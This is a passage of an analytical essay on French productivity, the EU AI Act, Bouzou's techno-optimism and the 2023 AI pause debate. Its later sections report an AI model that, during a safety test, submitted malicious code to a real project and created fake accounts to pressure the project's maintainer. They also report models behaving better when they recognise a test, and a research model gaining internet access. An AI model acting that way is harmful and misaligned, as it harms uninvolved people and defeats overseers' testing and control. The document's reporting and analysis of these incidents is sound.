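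French productivity was already weak before generative AI. The Conseil national de productivité's *Un monde en mutation* (2025) attributes the stagnation since 2019 mostly to growth that created many jobs relative to output. Subsidised apprenticeships, for instance, brought beginners into work, and beginners produce less per hour at first. As such policies wind down, productivity should recover somewhat even without AI, but commentators will be tempted to credit AI for the recovery.

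The Conseil national de productivité's breakdown by sector stops in early 2024, too soon to test the effect of generative AI. In its summary, the council expects a larger effect if people adopt and master the technology. That is reasonable, but for now the optimistic case for France is a forecast with little support in national statistics.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties according to four levels of risk and adds rules for general-purpose models.

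| Risk | Examples | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, most emotion recognition at work | Banned |
| High | Software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers | Risk management, suitable data, documentation, human oversight |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that AI is involved |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No new duties |

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many tasks. Their developers must document the models, give firms that build on them the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test for serious dangers and reduce them, secure the models against attack and report serious incidents.

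The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Most of the high-risk duties were also due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts. So in December 2026 these duties, which will cost ordinary businesses more than any other part of the Act, do not yet apply.

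### How much regulation explains

People who blame regulation for Europe's position in AI often combine the claims that rules raise costs, that they explain why Europe lags behind the United States, and that lighter rules would close the gap.

Rules raise costs. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance and verification would cost roughly €9,000 to €14,500 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, or 5 to 9% of its price. A supporting study estimated another €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that has to set up a quality management system from scratch. A start-up with one product can't spread that cost over many products, as a large software company can. National authorities add to the difficulty, and a heading in a French Sénat report describes France's public regulation of AI as "particularly complex".

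Rules can also stop products from appearing at all. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen and colleagues found that the EU's data protection law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones launched. Some of the lost apps may have been worthless or intrusive, but probably not all.

The AI Act is much harder to blame for Europe's lag, because the lag began before the Act existed. According to DG Trésor, output per hour grew 0.6 percentage points a year faster in the United States than in France between 1997 and 2019, which adds up to about 14%. Sectors that produce digital technology or use it heavily contributed 0.8 points a year to the gap, while France did slightly better than the United States in the rest of the economy.

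Funding is a large part of the explanation. Between 2013 and 2023, AI start-ups raised €29.5 billion of private funding in the EU and €289 billion in the United States, according to DG Trésor. Capital and regulation are not fully separate causes, since investors may avoid Europe partly because they expect strict rules. But the gap is tenfold and built up mostly before the Act was law, so there must be other causes too.

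Cette and Chaney (2025) point to America's more flexible economy and the lower cost of taking risks there. A company can afford to try more projects if closing the failed ones is cheap. Critics of regulation therefore have a better argument in employment law, which affects how much a failure costs, than in the AI Act. But Cette and Chaney also want the state to help companies use and produce AI, which goes well beyond removing rules.

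The European market is also fragmented. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that the remaining barriers between EU countries hold back trade in services as much as a 110% tariff would. The exact number is open to dispute, but a French start-up selling across Europe does face many languages, tax systems and company laws. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that EU companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. This matters less for France than for its neighbours, because France has plentiful nuclear power and exports electricity.

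Lighter rules alone would therefore probably not close the gap. Britain, a rough comparison, has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its AI start-ups raise more money relative to GDP than France's do, yet its productivity has grown slowly since 2008. A simpler Act might still help small companies, and it would cost the state little.

Some rules may even help AI spread. A company that buys recruitment software can't easily check whether the software rejects good candidates for bad reasons, and the candidates can't check at all. Reliable standards would let careful suppliers prove this to buyers. Cédric O, France's former digital minister and a co-founder of the AI company Mistral, makes a similar case in *Et si l'IA était enfin pensée pour les enfants ?*. He wants special certification for children's AI, but insists that Europe must also raise money, build ambitious companies and take risks.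 He has a commercial interest in certification, because his new company sells an AI speaker for children that he considers far safer than its rivals.

There is little evidence yet that the Act increases trust enough to speed up adoption. The French firms that told the Banque de France they lacked uses for AI would not obviously gain from either stronger or weaker rules.

The safety argument does not depend on adoption. At the Opecst hearing, Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor at Sorbonne University, warned that AI can mix true and false statements in ways people cannot tell apart, which could be disastrous, and asked whether human oversight would always be possible. Customers will pay for protection against errors that hurt them, but they have less reason to pay to protect strangers, such as the patients who suffer if a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers.

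## Bouzou on fear of AI and calls for a pause

Techno-optimism is the view that technological progress does more good than harm and that people can mostly manage the harms. Bouzou makes the economic case for it in his books on innovation and work. In *La civilisation de la peur* (2024), he writes about the fear that he believes makes people forget what France and humanity can do.

### What Bouzou means by a civilisation of fear

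A new edition of the book came out after the French parliament was dissolved in June 2024, and Bouzou summarised his case for it in a short signed passage. He accepts that justified fear can protect people, but writes that excessive and irrational fear creates distrust and feeds populism. He calls for a fight against the "merchants of fear". The publisher's description blames the gloom on the media, social networks and defeatist intellectuals full of resentment.

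Neither text mentions AI, and a search found no dated statement by Bouzou on the 2023 pause letter or on later calls to slow AI down. His argument is general, though, so it may also apply to AI.

Bouzou sensibly distinguishes justified fear from excessive fear, but in this passage he doesn't explain how to tell them apart. Almost everyone who worries about AI thinks the worry is justified. A critic who calls it excessive has to show that the danger is less likely or less serious than people believe. Resentment among intellectuals isn't evidence of that, because resentful people can be right about the danger.

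The link from fear to populism is also less certain than it sounds. In *Fear, Anger, and Voting for the Far Right* (2019), Pavlos Vasilopoulos and colleagues studied French voters after the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015. Angry voters were more likely to support the far-right National Front, but frightened voters were less likely to. Terrorism is very different from technology, so this doesn't refute Bouzou, but populism may stem from anger rather than the fear he blames.

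Bouzou also thinks that by 2050 work will probably be less arduous, much of the population will live to 100 in good health, and humanity will have slowed global warming. The prediction about long lives is extremely ambitious, because France had only about 30,000 people aged 100 or over in 2023. Global warming is an awkward example for a book that argues against alarm, because governments began to cut emissions only after scientists raised the alarm.

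### What the 2023 pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published the pause letter, an open letter, in March 2023. It called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as ITPro reported in *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, according to Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field.

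The signatories wrote that AI that competes with human intelligence poses serious risks to society and humanity, and that laboratories were racing to build ever more powerful systems without the necessary planning. These opening lines appeared in French in Les Echos' *Lettre ouverte des 1100 personnalités*. The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable and to cover every major developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, while other AI research could continue.

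*Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, as published by EMSNow, is hard to call catastrophist. It ends with the promise of "a flourishing future with AI" and a long "AI summer" in which society enjoys the technology it already has and adapts to it. The signatories shared much of Bouzou's hope for technology but disagreed with the AI laboratories about how fast to develop it.

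No major laboratory paused. Musk admitted in June 2023 that he hadn't expected anyone to agree to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). He had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, the same month he signed.

### Job loss, misuse and loss of control

The Wired report *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* highlighted two of the letter's fears, the automation of jobs and the spread of misinformation. The signatories also asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation to machines that outsmart them. Bouzou's arguments address some of these fears much more fully than others.

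He discusses job loss more than any other fear. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'intelligence artificielle n'a pas (encore) détruit l'emploi en France* (2026) reported that 62% of French people were worried, but described the economic research as more nuanced. Bouzou's theory of excessive fear would predict that gap. But the same fear can be exaggerated for a 50-year-old nurse and reasonable for a 23-year-old graduate looking for a first job in a field where firms have cut back on hiring beginners.

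Not everyone raising the alarm about jobs is a merchant of fear, either. *Les économistes commencent à se rallier à l'idée que l'IA détruit* reports that 16 Nobel laureates signed "We Must Act Now", a declaration that AI could outpace the industrial revolution. Daron Acemoglu signed it, although his estimate of AI's effect on growth is among the lowest that economists have published. In *Pourquoi nous devons cesser de parler d'intelligence artificielle générale*, Acemoglu (2026) objects to the race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or beats people at most economically valuable tasks. He wants companies to build tools that make human experience more valuable instead, a proposal that a techno-optimist could support.

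Bouzou's argument is much less helpful on misuse by people, because it concerns technology's average effect on society. A tool can help millions of bakers and plumbers while also helping a few criminals do enormous damage. He did tell the Uber inquiry that platforms needed tighter rules, so accepting controls against misuse would be consistent with his record.

Bouzou's arguments do least to address the fear of losing control of AI. His historical examples are about machines that put other people out of work but did what their owners wanted. A power loom could not pursue a task by means its owner had never chosen.

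### What past false alarms can prove

Someone could extend Bouzou's argument about the end of work to the other fears about AI. The argument would be that the many past panics about new technology proved unfounded, so this one probably will too.

The first problem is the choice of examples. Alarms about the end of work have a poor record, but other alarms about technology were right. Experts warned about asbestos around 1900 and leaded petrol in the 1920s, but governments took decades to act. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They judged that only four were clear cases of governments regulating a danger that did not exist. In many of the others, the risk was real or the science was still unsettled. The agency favours precaution, and a stricter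 judge might have counted more than four, but probably not most of the 88.

Some alarms also look false because people acted on them. Few computers failed on 1 January 2000, partly because programmers had spent years fixing the date bug. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it.

If an alarm about human extinction had ever been correct, nobody would be here to record it. Every surviving civilisation will therefore find that all its past alarms about extinction were false, whether the danger was small or large.

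The best reply on Bouzou's side is that companies have trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4 since March 2023, and civilisation is still under human control. A rough calculation shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose one person put the yearly risk of catastrophe at 20% and another put it at 2%. The chance of getting through the 3.7 years to December 2026 without a catastrophe would be 44% on the first estimate (0.8^3.7) and 93% on the second (0.98^3.7), so the lack of one favours the lower estimate by about two to one. That should make a pessimist somewhat less worried, but it cannot settle the matter, especially as the calculation assumes a constant risk and the systems keep getting more capable.

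A better version of the reply is that whoever raises the alarm bears the burden of proof. After so many failed predictions, a sceptic may reasonably ask for evidence about the actual systems before accepting a costly remedy, and in 2026 some such evidence existed.

### The attack on a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, published the evidence in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a test that July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It reports that no harm resulted.

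Researchers at the institute then replayed the scenario to find out why. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, which suggests that it didn't attack because it took everything for a simulation. When the researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so the failure was probably not simple ignorance. A developer therefore can't assume that a model which gives the right answer about harm will act on it.

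Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay. They also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

This was a small-scale loss of control, because the maintainer had nothing to do with the test and the institute meant them no harm. It also matters for misuse, since a criminal would want the same abilities with the same safeguards turned off. Fear of this kind of behaviour is justified by Bouzou's own distinction.

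The episode is still far from an AI that people cannot stop, and a techno-optimist could see it as a harm that people managed. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment, and the institute made its findings public. But the testers did not contain the safety test well enough to keep the attack from reaching a stranger, which weakens this defence.

### OpenAI's eleven-day halt

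The idea of a pause was also tested in 2026. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Axios had reported a two-week pause of some of OpenAI's training in August.

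The halt is evidence that the media didn't simply invent the risk, because people who knew the models in detail interrupted valuable work over it. But the halt doesn't show how large the risk was. Limited internet access is a modest breach, and a company may stop partly to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits.

*Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), from NVO, the magazine of the CGT trade union, argues that fear of extinction lets the technology giants steer public debate and influence how governments regulate them. Bouzou also distrusts alarm about AI, but NVO blames the industry he usually defends. Companies may well profit from such talk, but that doesn't make their claims false, any more than payment does for Asterès' studies. NVO goes too far in saying that research has tirelessly refuted the danger, because researchers such as Bengio and Russell take it seriously.

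OpenAI showed that a leading developer can stop, fix a problem and start again. The letter's signatories wanted every major developer to stop at once for six months, in a way that outsiders could check, which is much harder. OpenAI stopped for eleven days, acted alone and chose its own restart date. A company will accept a short halt on those terms more readily than a long one during which its competitors might overtake it.

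Whether rivals would stop depends largely on whether they could cheat. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and large data centres, which are difficult to hide. Inspectors could therefore check both, but their job would become harder over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer chips. A treaty would also need the United States and China to admit inspectors, and a six-month deadline would leave little time to negotiate that.

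Public opinion may be a smaller obstacle. *La faisabilité d'une pause*, by the French campaign group Pause IA, cites surveys in which nearly 70% of people support a pause and more than 60% favour an international treaty banning artificial general intelligence. Pause IA has an interest in choosing favourable surveys, and respondents give up nothing by saying yes. Bouzou's supporters could cite the same numbers as proof of a culture of fear. The surveys can't settle whether that fear is justified, because they only measure how common it is.

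Delay would also have an economic cost. If AI adds one percentage point a year to French growth, starting six months later would lower output by about 0.5%, or roughly €15 billion a year in an economy of €3,000 billion. With Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points, the loss would be about €1 billion a year. Both figures are probably too high for a pause in training alone, since firms could go on adopting existing models. The difficulty of enforcing a six-month pause is therefore a stronger argument against it than the economic cost.

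### Laurent Alexandre and the French debate

Laurent Alexandre, a doctor and essayist, is one of the most outspoken French commentators on AI. On 7 April 2026, he told a National Assembly fact-finding mission that people massively underestimate it. He criticised Luc Julia, the French engineer who helped create Apple's assistant Siri, for being too reassuring about what AI can do. A search found no dated debate between Alexandre and Bouzou, so only their separate statements can be compared.

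Alexandre set out his position in *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, an interview about his co-written book on the 2027 presidential election. He expects AI to surpass the intelligence of almost all humans in 2027, and superintelligence to arrive during the next president's term. The quotation at the top of the interview omits "almost", which slightly supports the view of Bouzou's publisher on how the media treat bad news. Alexandre's example is mathematics, where AI now outperforms researchers who had said it never could.

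AI's results in mathematics in 2026 support the example. The general forecast is harder to judge, because "intelligence" could mean proving theorems, running a company or repairing a boiler, and AI is not equally good at all of these. If Alexandre is right about most of them, Bouzou could no longer defend the future of work, as he did in 2017, by claiming that people will keep abilities that machines lack. He would have to rely instead on the argument that people can find work even where machines are better at everything.

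Alexandre is alarmed but does not call for a pause. He says France is in denial and can no longer delay adapting. He wants universities to prepare students to work with AI, and he would dismiss senior civil servants who do not understand it. He thinks AI could, rationally speaking, govern better than politicians, but that handing it power would be extremely dangerous. He also thinks AI should not improve itself without control or make decisions without human permission.

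The limit on self-improvement is narrower than the pause the 2023 signatories wanted, since companies could keep training larger models as long as people stayed in charge of the process. It would still be hard to define. Developers already use AI to write code for the next generation of models, so a rule would have to specify how much of that work a person must check. An engineer who approves a thousand changes a day has very little control over the process.

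Alexandre and Bouzou agree on more than their tone suggests. Bouzou's publisher was already predicting an upheaval from AI in 2013, and Alexandre expects one across every profession. Both think France's education and training system is badly unprepared. Bouzou accepts that some fear is justified, which is compatible with Alexandre's limits but doesn't commit Bouzou to them. They disagree most about what is holding France back. Bouzou thinks it is too much fear, while Alexandre thinks the French have not yet understood what is coming.
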